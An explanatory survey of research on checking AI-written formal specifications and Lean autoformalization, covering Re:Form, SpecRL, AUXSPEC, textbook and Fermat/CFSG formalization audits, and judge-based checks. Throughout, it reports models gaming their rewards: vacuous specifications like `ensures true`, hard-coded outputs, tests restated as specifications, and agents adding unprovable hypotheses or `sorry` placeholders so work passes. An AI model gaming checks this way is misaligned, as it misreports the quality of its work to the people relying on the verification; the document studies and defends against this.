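Most training runs in this area use Dafny, a programming language from Microsoft Research with a built-in verifier. A Dafny method can have preconditions, marked `requires`, which restrict its inputs, and postconditions, marked `ensures`, which describe its outputs. Programmers also add loop invariants, conditions that hold on every pass through a loop, to help the proof. Dafny turns all of this into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. The solver sometimes fails to prove a true claim, but it is designed never to accept a false one.

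This method, adapted from an example by Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty:

```dafny
method Max(a: array<nat>) returns (m: int)
  ensures true
{
  m := -1;
  for i := 0 to a.Length {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
  }
}
```

Dafny verifies it, but the postcondition `ensures true` holds whatever the method returns. Dafny would accept the same postcondition if the body were only `return 7;`. Requiring `m` to be at least as large as every element is better, but it still allows the answer 100 for the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. A precise specification needs three clauses:

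```dafny
ensures a.Length == 0 ==> m == -1                      -- empty array
ensures a.Length > 0 ==> m in a[..]                    -- m is an element
ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> m >= a[k]    -- no element is larger
```

We can treat a specification as the set of input–output pairs it allows. It is sound if the set contains every pair the program can produce, and complete if the set contains no others. Dafny proves only soundness. The postcondition `ensures true` allows every pair, so it is sound for any program. The precondition `requires false` has the same effect, because it excludes every input, so the postcondition never applies.

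Weak specifications cause problems in larger programs because Dafny verifies a method's callers using the method's specification, not its code. If the only postcondition on `Max` is `ensures true`, Dafny can't prove anything about the result in a method that calls it.

### When the model writes the specification

*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to add specifications and invariants to existing Dafny programs. The models were first fine-tuned on 3,000 programs with specifications written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then trained with GRPO on another 4,500. In one version, the reward depended only on whether the result compiled and verified. The verification rate rose during training, but the quality of the specifications kept falling. The models left out clauses that Dafny could not prove and wrote trivial ones that it could. Each additional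 clause can make the proof fail, so a model can easily raise its verification rate by specifying less.

To counter this, Yan and colleagues added a reward for specifications at least as strong as Claude's reference. Dafny itself checks two implications:

- Reference precondition ⇒ generated precondition. The new specification must cover every input that the reference covers.
- Reference precondition ⇒ (generated postcondition ⇒ reference postcondition). On those inputs, the new specification must guarantee at least as much.

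`ensures true` fails the second check unless the reference is equally empty. `ensures false` implies any reference, but it fails verification because no program that returns a result can satisfy it.

The added reward stopped the decline in quality but slightly lowered the verification rate. The table shows the largest model's results on 300 harder programs, each chaining several functions together. The gap is the share of outputs that verify but are not at least as strong as the reference.

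| Training | Verified | Verified and at least as strong as the reference | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 8.3% | 4.7% | 3.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO with the added reward | 14.0% | 7.7% | 6.3 |

Both rates rose by more than 60%, but the share of verified outputs that matched the reference's strength stayed at about 55%. The faithful share also changed little when Su and colleagues trained with a judge's score.

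Once a specification is stronger than Claude's reference specification, this reward does not encourage the model to make it more precise. The models sometimes went further anyway. For about 8% of programs, at least one of 128 outputs contained a meaningful postcondition that none of the fine-tuned model's 128 outputs had.

### When the given specification is weak

A model cannot weaken a specification that someone else wrote in advance. In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model ready-made Dafny specifications, derived from a collection of programming problems called APPS, and had it write the code. The model's average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

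Tan then read the outputs for the five held-out tasks that the training system had logged. They had become very short and barely changed from one checkpoint to the next. For a task about packing cowbells, the only postcondition was that the result must not be negative. With new names and without the precondition, the program looks like this:

```dafny
method PackCowbells(n: int, k: int, L: seq<int>) returns (answer: int)
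  ensures answer >= 0
{
  answer := 0;     // the model's whole solution
}
```

In another task, about the area of a farm, the specification contained a helper function that computes the answer. Simplified in the same way, it amounts to this:

```dafny
function Remaining(a: int, b: int): int
{ (a - 1) * (b - 1) }

method FarmArea(a: int, b: int) returns (area: int)
  ensures area == Remaining(a, b)
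{
  area := Remaining(a, b);     // the model's whole solution
}
```

Tan calls both cases specification hacking, but they have different consequences. The cowbell program is wrong, so counting it as solved overstates how many programs work. The farm program is right as long as the helper is. Counting it overstates only the model's ability, since the task had already supplied the solution.

The third problem was that code earned partial credit for compiling even when it did not verify, and the model drifted towards templates that reliably compiled. The 0.581 figure is therefore an average reward, not the share of tasks with a verified solution. Five tasks are also too few to estimate how much of the increase came from hacking.

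To fix this, Tan used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate 2,334 Dafny tasks from a broader benchmark on whether the specification matched the original problem, whether it leaked the solution, and how hard the task was. The filter kept 1,149 tasks. It kept only 29% of the APPS tasks, compared with 58% of the others, so the first run seems to have used an unusually poor source, although the filter also removed tasks for being too easy.

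On the filtered tasks, the held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then fell to 0.097. The drop from 0.581 to 0.247 cannot be attributed to hacking alone, because the new tasks were also harder and required a different output format.

A later run did better, using a 30-billion-parameter model that could read the verifier's errors and try up to four times. A solution on the first attempt received a reward of 1, and each further attempt multiplied the reward by 0.75. Changing the specification or bypassing the verifier, for example with `assume false`, carried a penalty of 0.5. The share of held-out tasks verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The 5.4% figure is a better baseline than the 9.7% given in Tan's summary, which is the smaller model's final average reward with one attempt.

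### Tests for specifications

Tan's filter depends on a language model's opinion of each specification. Huang and colleagues instead test specifications against what the program actually does. Their system, SpecRL, trains models on the same task as Re:Form, adding specifications to existing programs. Before training, it builds a set of "spectests" for each program:

1. A language model proposes inputs, five by default.
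2. Dafny runs the program on each input and records the output.
3. The language model proposes plausible wrong outputs, three per input.

The program always gives the same output for the same input, so it can never produce the wrong outputs. A complete specification rejects all of them. For `Max`, the examples pair [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] with the wrong outputs 14 (the sum), 100 and 3, and the empty array with 99.

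The table shows the result of each check on five specifications of `Max`. The second and third are examples from Huang and colleagues, and the second is also the reference for the strength comparison. Where a specification is provable, the result is for a program with suitable loop invariants.

| Specification | Verifies | At least as strong as the reference | Spectests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
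| `ensures true` | Yes | No | 0 of 4 |
| Array must be non-empty; no element exceeds `m` | Yes | Yes | 1 of 4 |
| No element exceeds `m`; `m` is an element if the array is non-empty | Yes | Yes | 3 of 4 |
| All three clauses of the precise specification | Yes | Yes | 4 of 4 |
| `ensures false` | No | Yes | 4 of 4 |

The strength comparison gives the same result for the three middle rows, but the spectests distinguish them. Spectests cannot replace verification because, as the last row shows, an impossible specification rejects everything.

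The reward has four stages, and an output must pass each one to reach the next. The output earns 0.05 for containing extractable code, 0.15 for compiling, 0.30 for verifying, and up to 0.50 in proportion to the share of spectests it rejects. The three middle rows would earn 0.625, 0.875 and 1.

Under these stages alone, `ensures true` would receive a reward of 0.50, more than the 0.20 for a meaningful specification that compiles but fails to verify. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero reward to trivial specifications such as `ensures true` and `requires false`. Outputs that contain `assume` statements or alter the program also get zero.

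They trained on 4,389 programs and tested on 232 from the harder collection that Yan and colleagues had built. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward in the style of Re:Form, which replaces the spectests with a yes-or-no check against the reference. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model with eight attempts per program:

| Training | Verified | Spectests rejected | At least as strong as the reference |
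|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 11.2% | 21.4% | 6.5% |
| Re:Form-style reward | 14.2% | 20.0% | 7.8% |
| SpecRL | 16.8% | 27.0% | 9.1% |

SpecRL also did better on the strength comparison, even though the other reward targeted it directly. This is good evidence that the models did more than learn to satisfy spectests. SpecRL's verification rate was higher too, even though stronger specifications are harder to prove. Huang and colleagues attribute this to programs with several methods, where a caller's proof needs a strong specification of the method it calls.

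In one example, the yes-or-no check gives full reward to a specification that is still too weak. A method searches a list for an item with a given name and returns `found`. The reference specification requires only that if `found` is true, such an item exists, so a method that always returned false would satisfy it. The reference rejects 2 of 8 spectests. The model trained with the Re:Form-style reward added that `found` must be true if the *first* item matches. That specification is stronger than the reference and earned the full reward, but it rejects only 5 of 8. The SpecRL model's specification requires `found` to be true exactly when some item matches, and it rejects all eight.

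Removing parts of the reward confirmed that both checks matter. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and one attempt, training on the full reward led to specifications that rejected 22.2% of spectests, and 4.4% of the outputs verified. The rejection rate fell to 19.1% without the spectests in the reward. Removing the verification stage instead raised it to 29.4%, but the share of outputs that verified fell below the 1.7% measured before reinforcement learning. The model's specifications had become more like the one in the last row of the `Max` table, rejecting wrong outputs with conditions that Dafny could not prove.

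Even without spectests, the rejection rate stayed above the fine-tuned model's 17.8%, whereas in Re:Form specification quality fell when verification was the only goal. The two studies measure quality differently, but the zero reward for trivial specifications may also have helped, if the version without spectests kept it.

All of these rates are low in absolute terms. The best 7-billion-parameter model verified one program in six and rejected about a quarter of the wrong outputs. With eight attempts, GPT-5.1, the strongest general model in the comparison, verified 22.8% of programs and rejected 26.3% of wrong outputs. Huang and colleagues did not test the much stronger models of late 2026.

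### From an English problem to a testable specification

Re:Form and SpecRL both start from a finished program. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a programming problem in English and trains models to write the specification in Lean, which is much closer to statement translation. It takes its tests from reference solutions to the problem and finalizes them before the model writes anything.

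Lean often cannot run the most natural form of a specification. One problem asks whether a list of numbers contains a stretch of at least two whose sum is a multiple of *k*. The natural postcondition is that the answer is true exactly when there are two positions and an integer *n* such that the numbers between the positions add up to *n* × *k*. A program can't try every integer *n*. The model therefore also writes an executable postcondition, which tries only positions within the list and tests for divisibility. A theorem in the file states that the two versions agree on all valid inputs. Lean can then run tests like these:

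```lean
#guard hasGoodSubarray_check ([23, 2, 4, 6, 7], 6) true       -- 2 + 4 = 6
#guard !(hasGoodSubarray_check ([23, 2, 4, 6, 7], 6) false)   -- must reject
```

The second test would catch a postcondition that accepts everything. Language-model judges then check whether the specification captures the problem. They also reject what Wang and colleagues call tautological specifications, which merely compute the answer with an algorithm. Unlike a vacuous statement, such a specification can be very restrictive.

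An output scores 1 if it passes every stage. Otherwise, its score depends on where it first failed: 0.1 for failing to compile, 0.2 for failing a test, 0.1 for being tautological, and 0.4 for failing the final judgment of quality. The score for tautological specifications is deliberately low because, at 0.3, they would have scored above average in groups where no output passed, and training would have reinforced them.

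The model's file includes the test commands, so further rules protect the tests. A command like `#guard true` always passes and tests nothing, so a test counts towards the required number (usually 12 for a specification) only if it calls something the model defined. The reward drops to 0.1 if the file has too few real tests or an altered test case, and to 0 if the model writes special cases for the test inputs.

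Training with the full reward raised the share of specifications that were acceptable in one attempt from 10.1% to 58.6% for a 9-billion-parameter model, and from 18.7% to 65.7% for a 27-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues also trained the smaller model with parts of the reward removed. The table compares the runs at similar points in training and includes results for a second task, in which the model writes the program itself.

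| Reward | Training problems used | Acceptable specifications | Acceptable programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0 | 10.1% | 13.1% |
| Full reward | 4,162 | 34.9% | 65.0% |
| No test execution | 4,111 | 24.3% | 34.4% |
| No judges, step 100 | 3,030 | 35.8% | 67.0% |
| No judges, step 150 | 4,556 | 20.0% | 54.8% |

The judges were poor at spotting faulty programs, so removing the tests did the most damage to program correctness. Removing the judges did no visible harm for the first 100 steps, so a shorter run would have missed the problem. The model then began to restate the given test cases as the specification. Between steps 50 and 150, tautological specifications rose from 1.9% to 58.8% of its test outputs. By the end, 84.7% of training outputs counted as successes under the reward, but only 20.0% of specifications on the test set were acceptable.

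Scores on Verina, an outside benchmark with expert-written references, confirm the diagnosis. The final model from the run without judges got 88.4% of specifications right when the prompt included test cases and 52.0% when it did not. The fully trained model got 87.0% right with test cases and 73.7% without them. These results are useful because Wang and colleagues' own test set uses the same acceptance criteria as the reward, including judges.

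### Errors that survive proofs and tests

Verification does not show that the specification is right, and tests show this only for the cases they include. The checks in Re:Form and SpecRL also judge the specification against the program. If the program has a bug, a sound and complete specification describes the buggy behaviour, and SpecRL's tests would reject a specification of the correct behaviour.

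Yan and colleagues tried their model on six small programs with common bugs. In three cases, the specification verified. In the other three, the model wrote conditions that the program should have met, and Dafny rejected the buggy code. The failed proofs exposed the bugs, but a reward for verification would have counted them as failures.

Wang and colleagues can check specifications against the original problem, but some errors still get through. A pipeline of larger models wrote specifications for 3,037 problems, all of which passed the tests and the main specification judges. When Wang and colleagues tried to prove that the two versions of each postcondition agree, they found errors in 31 problems (1.0%), mostly in the natural version, which the tests never run.

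An expert then reviewed 300 of the problems in full and found errors in 21. Attempts to prove the reference programs correct revealed one more, for a total of 22 (7.3%). In nine of the 300, both versions of the postcondition contained the same misunderstanding, so a proof that they agree could not have revealed it.

The tests were occasionally wrong too. In four problems, a test labelled a valid input as invalid, and the pipeline narrowed the precondition until the test passed.

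Two of the researchers also reviewed 100 specifications that the trained models had written and the checks had accepted. They confirmed that 90 were correct, and the other ten all had errors in the precondition. Most problems have only three tests with invalid inputs, which cannot cover every way a precondition might separate valid from invalid inputs. If a precondition is too narrow, a program can pass verification and still fail on inputs that the original problem allows.

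## Audits and failure reports from working pipelines

The people who run a benchmark compare each translation with its source, but a working pipeline usually accepts any translation that compiles. Its builders find the errors that compilation missed only if they read or run the outputs. Several teams did this in 2026 and found wrong translations that their pipelines had counted as successes.

### Five failures in a novelty checker

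Porto built AViD Journal, a program that tries to decide whether the theorems in a mathematical paper are new. A language model translates each theorem into Lean. The program then tries to prove the statement with Lean's automatic proof commands, assuming that anything they can prove is trivial. It also searches Mathlib and two large indexes of published theorems for earlier versions. If the translation is wrong, the program checks the wrong theorem for triviality.

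At first, any file that compiled counted as a success. Five failures followed, each of which got past the remedy for the one before:

1. The first run produced five files, and all of them were empty. An empty file compiles because there is nothing in it to reject. Porto then required at least one theorem, lemma or definition.
2. The model met this requirement with the placeholder `def CongruentNumber := True`. Porto strengthened the prompt to forbid trivial definitions.
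3. For the same paper, the model now defined congruent numbers correctly but left out the theorem about them. The natural guard is to require a theorem as well as a definition.
4. The next failure was a definition with `sorry` as its body, which has a name and a type but no content. AViD has to allow `sorry` after a theorem, because it translates statements without proofs, so its check must also look at where the word appears.
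5. Finally, a file with faithful definitions stated only one direction of an equivalence.

A program can detect the first four failures from the Lean code alone, but not the fifth, because a one-way implication is a valid theorem and only a comparison with the paper reveals the missing direction. Porto concludes that human auditing can't be eliminated. That is right for tests that look only at the code, but too strong as a general claim, since language-model judges also read the paper and can catch such omissions, though not reliably.

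Porto then ran the pipeline on ten papers. Five had been withdrawn because someone else had already proved the result, and the other five were ordinary papers from the same fields and years. Porto read the seven translations that compiled and found four faithful. Of the other three, one had `sorry` in its central definition and one gave half of an equivalence, so two of the known failures had recurred. The third concerned percolation, a topic in probability, and defined the event it studied as the set of all outcomes, which makes it certain to happen.

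Seven translations are too few to show how often such translations fail. Four were faithful, and the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 18% to 90%. The sample is also biased. All four faithful translations came from a set of five withdrawn papers, and Porto had chosen the translating model, Qwen 3.7-max, because it was the only one of four candidates to succeed on that set. None of the three translations from ordinary papers was faithful. The ordinary papers may also have been harder, since two others had statements too long for the model to handle.

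### Whole textbooks

Coding agents can now translate entire textbooks into Lean, including the proofs. A finished proof shows that a statement is true, but the statement may still be weaker than the one in the source. Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, looked for weakened statements in three projects. Their own project, OpenMath, covers a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations, a subject largely missing from Mathlib. The others were RepoProver, in which thousands of agents worked on a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, and M2F, which covers hundreds of pages of analysis.

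Their rubric consists of two questions. Does the Lean statement imply the source? Does the source imply the Lean statement?

| Lean implies source | Source implies Lean | Verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Faithful | The same claim in different notation |
| Yes | No | Stronger | The source claims that suitable constants exist, and the Lean version gives formulas for them |
| No | Yes or no | Different | The source covers matrices of every size, and the Lean version covers only sizes 1 to 7 |

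Meek and colleagues treat the first two verdicts as acceptable. The questions help a judge avoid the common mistake of reading an added hypothesis as extra content. An added hypothesis makes a theorem weaker, because the theorem then applies to fewer cases. The rubric also requires similar meaning, since any two provable theorems imply each other in the strict logical sense.

A loophole in the judge's instructions lets several Lean theorems that each cover part of the source get the middle verdict even when some cases are missing. Few statements received that verdict, so the effect on the results is probably small.

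DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged each Lean statement against its source. In a second test, based on back-translation, the same model translated the Lean without seeing the source, and gpt-oss-120b compared the translation with the source.

| | OpenMath | M2F | RepoProver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements judged directly | 95 | 1,864 | 1,438 |
| Faithful | 54% | 73% | 82% |
| Stronger | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Different | 42% | 25% | 18% |
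| Different, according to the second test | 40% | 26% | 19% |
| Agreement between the two tests | 73% | 75% | 78% |

The only unfinished proofs in RepoProver's code are five exercises that its builders left open on purpose, but the judge rejected almost one in five statements.

The M2F column measures something different from the other columns because M2F released only Lean code. For all but 30 statements, the judge compared the code with the comment M2F had written above it. If the code and comment both misstate the textbook in the same way, this comparison would not show it.

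The two tests reject similar numbers of statements but often not the same ones. In OpenMath, the published totals imply that 26 statements failed both tests and another 26 failed only one. For RepoProver, two judges rejecting statements at random at these rates would agree about 70% of the time, so 78% agreement only weakly supports the individual verdicts.

A human check gives better support. Two of the researchers regraded 20 OpenMath statements, ten that the direct judge had accepted and ten that it had rejected. They agreed with all of the acceptances and eight of the rejections. If 80% of OpenMath's 40 rejections are likewise real errors, about a third of its statements are wrong. Nobody checked the other two projects this way. In RepoProver, where errors seem to be rarer, a larger share of the rejections may be the judge's mistakes.

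Both mistaken rejections came from unfamiliarity with Mathlib's conventions. In one, the textbook calls a matrix stable if some constant bounds the size of all its powers. The Lean version, slightly simplified, is:

```lean
def PowerBounded (M : ℝ) (a : A) : Prop := ∀ k : ℕ, ‖a ^ k‖ ≤ M
```

The judge objected that this definition requires a particular bound *M*, whereas the textbook requires only that some bound exists. But Mathlib definitions often take such a value as a parameter, and one can write the textbook's notion as `∃ M, PowerBounded M a`, where ∃ means "there exists".

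The confirmed errors fall into three groups:

- Missing parts: one definition in the textbook introduces three quantities through four equations, and the Lean version defines only one of them.
- Added hypotheses: one theorem acquired a bound on the size of a matrix, and another acquired the condition that a matrix is invertible.
- Restricted range: a theorem about *n* × *n* matrices for every *n* became seven separate theorems, for *n* = 1 to *n* = 7. No finite number of such theorems adds up to the general one.

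An agent that has to finish a proof can make the theorem easier by adding hypotheses and restricting ranges. One of the added hypotheses is called `h_norm_obligation`, which suggests that the agent assumed a step it could not prove. The pipeline limits increases in the number of `sorry`s, but an assumption does not count as one.

Meek and colleagues suggest that OpenMath has the highest error rate because Mathlib covers so little of its subject. This is plausible, but the three projects also used different agents and differ greatly in size.

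### A translator without a language model

Silent errors also occur when no language model is involved. *A Trust Ledger and an Execution Check* (Singavarapu and Bhatt, 2026) describes a conventional program that translates C code into a form that an interpreter written in Lean can run. The program leaves a labelled hole wherever it cannot translate something. It translated 5,222 of 8,602 functions (60.7%) in SQLite, a widely used database, without leaving holes.

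Having no holes does not make a function correct. Three ordinary features of C produced well-typed translations with the wrong behaviour:

- Characters: in C, `'x'` is a number, the character's code. The translator turned it into a piece of text, so the test `*p == 'x'` compared a number with text and always failed. A loop that should have counted the letter x returned 0 for every input.
- Loops that test at the end: `do { n = n + 1; } while (0)` runs once in C, so *n* goes from 0 to 1. The translator moved the test to the start, and *n* stayed at 0.
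- Functions with any number of arguments, such as `printf`: the translator packed the extra arguments together as Python does, which is not how C handles them.

Singavarapu and Bhatt found the character error by running the translated code and the loop error by comparing a small test program with compiled C. A test suite exposed the third error. After they fixed the character error, the loop gave the right counts, but the number of holes in their SQLite sample stayed at 5,033, so anyone tracking only that number would have concluded that the fix did nothing.

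For functions like `printf`, the fix was to refuse calls with extra arguments, because the translator has no correct way to handle them. A refusal is better than a wrong answer because users can see the refusal. The test suite now contains the correct and faulty versions for all three errors, so the build fails if any of the faults returns.

The report shows that such errors exist but not how common they are, since nobody has systematically compared the translated SQLite functions with the originals. That comparison is possible because the original C code can be compiled and run to get the right answer for any input. A theorem written in English can't be run, so someone has to read the translation to check it.

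### When checking takes longer than translating

*Lean-GAP* shows how much work this reading can take. It aims to translate all 1,966 exercises in Dummit and Foote's standard graduate textbook, *Abstract Algebra*. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which could read compiler errors and retry, produced at least one compiling declaration for 95.5% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4.7 judged 51.2% of Codex's files faithful, 38.4% partly faithful, and the rest unfaithful or vacuous. The first percentage is a share of exercises and the others are shares of all files, including any that don't compile, so subtracting them doesn't show how many files compiled without being fully faithful, but many must have.

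The project therefore requires two people to approve every translation. A contributor first rewrites the exercise as a self-contained claim, adding any notation and hypotheses introduced earlier in the textbook section. They then write the Lean statement, or edit one from a language model, and a program confirms that it compiles. A second mathematician compares the two versions and either approves the translation or sends it back.

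This checking took more time than any other step, even though the material was standard and the reviewers had doctorates in mathematics or were advanced graduate students. They had finished 430 exercises, just over a fifth of the book, when they published the dataset. Review is harder because the exercises have no Lean proofs, so reviewers cannot rely on a failed proof to reveal a missing hypothesis. When Mathlib changes a definition that an approved translation uses, someone has to update the translation, and it goes through review again.

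### Fermat's Last Theorem: one statement to read

A large formal proof can need much less reading than a set of exercises, provided that people care mainly about its final theorem. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. It has about 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people at the company wrote none of the mathematics, and their only line of Lean was the statement of the goal. In Lean, the theorem can look like this:

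```lean
theorem fermat : ∀ n x y z : ℕ,
  n > 2 → x > 0 → y > 0 → z > 0 → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

To understand the statement, a reader only needs to know what natural numbers, addition and powers are. It doesn't use subtraction, division or matrix inverses, which Lean defines in ways that could surprise the reader.

The remaining task was to confirm that the 13 million lines prove this statement and not a similar one. The platform on which the agents worked had compiled each proof separately, trusting the statements of the theorems it used. Anthropic therefore made several further checks:

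1. The team recompiled every theorem outside the platform, and then built the whole proof as a single project. The build fails if the final theorem depends on `sorry` or on any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones.
2. The same build derives Mathlib's own version of Fermat's Last Theorem from the agents' version.
3. Comparator, the Lean tool for checking untrusted proofs, confirmed that the statement matches a reference file that uses only Mathlib, and ran the entire proof through Lean's kernel again.
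4. Nanoda, a separately written kernel, accepted every declaration.

Even when Lean marks a proof as correct, its axioms need checking. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a short, bogus proof that exploited a bug, since fixed. The only sign that the proof was bogus was an extra axiom.

Anthropic also shared the proof with Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who leads a human effort to formalize the same theorem. Buzzard said the proof assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics.

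These checks do not show that the intermediate theorems match their sources, and some of the theorems do not match. The proof includes results named after Mazur, Ribet, Wiles, and Langlands and Tunnell, but only in the special cases the argument needs. The project's documentation warns readers not to cite them as the general theorems. Under the textbook rubric, a judge would have to mark them "Different". The final theorem is unaffected, because the kernel has checked that it follows from the versions the agents proved.

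False intermediate statements would not have harmed the result either, but the agents could have wasted a lot of time trying to prove them. They therefore usually reviewed each other's statements before anyone attempted a proof, and caught several false ones. One false lemma still passed a review on the last day. Another agent then found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first reviewer had only argued about.

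### Finite simple groups: a short statement with long definitions

The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case. A group is a collection of symmetries that one can combine and undo, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem states that each finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced in October a complete Lean proof of about 43.1 million lines, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 24 days under human direction.

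Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Lean's kernel checked every logical step of the proof, and they have published the code with a map of the proof. Finishing the proof exposed many errors in the published literature, including dropped hypotheses, which can make a lemma unprovable. Most of the errors were minor, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record.

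Even after the kernel approves the proof, a reader has to check the definitions of all the families and all 26 exceptions to judge whether the main theorem is the classification that mathematicians know. In *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, van Doorn (2019) presented an earlier Lean version of the statement, written by people and without a proof. It defines most of the sporadic groups by presentations, which are lists of generators and the equations they satisfy. In a discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), Johan Commelin argued that people should write the statement by hand even if AI might do the proofs, and Mario Carneiro warned against definitions that are technically true but unhelpful, such as "the simple group with this many elements".

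A finished proof rules out some mistakes in the definitions. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, described a different group, the real Monster would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false and unprovable. But if someone defined a sporadic group as any finite simple group outside the infinite families, the theorem would be true by definition and its proof would take a few lines. Reviewers therefore need to look mainly for definitions that include too much.

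One way to test a definition is to prove known facts about the group it describes. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs eight of the infinite families and 15 of the sporadic groups, and proves how many elements each group has and that it is simple. If someone proved that a group in the classification has the same structure as Höhn's version, a mistake would go unnoticed only if it occurred in both. Two different simple groups can have the same number of elements, so comparing sizes is not enough. Höhn separates two such families by counting the kinds of symmetry that undo themselves when applied twice.

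## Trials of added checks: what they catch and what they miss

Reading every definition closely is too slow for most translations, so several teams have added automatic checks of meaning to the compile check and measured the effect. The simplest is a language-model judge whose check the translator has to pass before it can stop.

### A judge inside the loop

In *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to call two tools as it translates problems into Lean. The syntax check compiles the draft and returns Lean's errors. In the consistency check, two other models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, judge whether the draft matches the problem, and the draft passes only if both judge that it does. The translator must compile again after any change, and it finishes only when a draft passes both checks. The table gives the results for one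 attempt, with faithfulness measured by the consistency check.

| Tools | ProverBench: compile | ProverBench: faithful | CombiBench: compile | CombiBench: faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 60.9% | 50.8% | 23.7% |
| Syntax check | 94.3% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 41.7% |
| Both checks | 94.3% | 89.8% | 86.7% | 65.4% |

On ProverBench, the syntax check widened the gap from 13.0 to 18.6 points, much as compiler feedback did for the GPT-5.2 agent. Adding the consistency check cut the gap to 4.5 points. The compile rates in the last two rows are identical to two decimal places, probably because both rows describe the same runs, scored before and after the revisions that the consistency check prompted. If so, the comparison isolates that check's effect well, but it doesn't show what a model trained with the compiler alone would do.

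The main weakness is that the same two models guide the translator and grade its output. A run finishes when they accept a draft, so a finished run will almost certainly score well.

These judges also make many mistakes. In a test on correct Lean statements and slightly edited versions with a different meaning, the pair accepted 5.8% of the edited versions and rejected 40% of the correct ones. Individually, the models accepted 8.3% and 9.5% of the edited versions. If their mistakes were independent, the pair would have accepted only 0.8%, so the two models must wrongly accept many of the same edited versions.

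Repeated attempts give those errors more chances to get through. The share of drafts that passed the consistency check fell from 69.5% on the first attempt to 8.8% on the eighth. If the judges accept 5.8% of wrong drafts, about six in ten of the drafts that pass on the eighth attempt are wrong. This estimate is rough because a model's own mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than the edits in the test.

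Three experts also graded 100 translations per test set, from this system and from Goedel-Formalizer, the strongest earlier system. The table shows this system's lead according to the judges and according to the experts.

| Test set | Lead according to the judges (points) | Lead according to the experts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH-Lite | 9.1 | 3 |
| ProverBench | 10.1 | 4 |
| CombiBench | 29.1 | 27 |

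The experts confirmed the large lead on CombiBench, but even with both checks, they accepted only 49 of the 100 translations there, while 90 compiled. The experts could see the judges' verdicts, which may have influenced their grades. They did not grade the version with only the syntax check, so there are no human grades to measure how much the consistency check contributed.

### A vacuous statement that passed both checks

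Guo and colleagues print one translation as an example of success. In a club of 100 ladies, each has had tea with exactly 56 others, and the 50 members of the Board have all had tea with one another. The task is to prove that the club splits into two groups, within each of which everyone has had tea with everyone else. Slightly rearranged, the translation is:

```lean
theorem tea_club (G : SimpleGraph (Fin 100))
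  (hdeg   : ∀ v, G.degree v = 56)
  (hboard : ∃ S : Finset (Fin 100), S.card = 50 ∧
              ∀ u ∈ S, ∀ v ∈ S, G.Adj u v)       -- the Board
  : ∃ A B : Finset (Fin 100), A ∪ B = Finset.univ ∧ A ∩ B = ∅ ∧
      (∀ u ∈ A, ∀ v ∈ A, G.Adj u v) ∧
      (∀ u ∈ B, ∀ v ∈ B, G.Adj u v) := by sorry
```

Here `G.Adj u v` means that *u* and *v* have had tea together. The Board condition applies to every *u* and *v* in *S*, including when they are the same person, so each Board member must have had tea with herself. But a `SimpleGraph` in Mathlib never connects a point to itself, so no Board can meet the condition and the theorem is vacuous.

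The consistency check accepted this translation and labeled it exact. Requiring *u* ≠ *v* in both the hypothesis and the conclusion would fix it. A program could have caught the error by trying to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, which takes a few lines of Lean.

### Rewarding accurate self-criticism

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ReForm*, trained a model to write a statement, criticise it and revise it, all within one response and without calling Lean. In training, the final statement earned a reward of 1 if it compiled and the judge CriticLean-14B found it faithful. Each criticism also earned 1 if a larger model, Qwen3-235B, found it accurate, which discourages the translator from approving its own faulty drafts. The training method values step *t* of a response at

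*G*ₜ = clip(*r*ₜ + γ*G*ₜ₊₁, *r*ₘᵢₙ, *r*ₘₐₓ)

where *r*ₜ is the step's own reward, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and "clip" cuts the value off at the lowest and highest possible rewards.

Without clipping, criticism could get more reward than translation. Suppose γ = 1 and one response contains three accurate criticisms and a wrong final statement, while another contains one accurate criticism and a correct final statement. Without clipping, the first step scores 3 in the first response and 2 in the second. With clipping, both score 1, and only the response with the correct final statement gets any reward for its last step.

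The table shows the faithfulness rates of the 8-billion-parameter model with parts of the method removed.

| Version | miniF2F | ProofNet | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.7% | 65.6% | 57.3% |
| No reward for criticism | 87.7% | 65.6% | 52.1% |
| No clipping | 84.0% | 59.6% | 48.9% |
| No reinforcement learning | 85.2% | 62.3% | 49.4% |
| No self-criticism | 82.7% | 59.1% | 40.8% |

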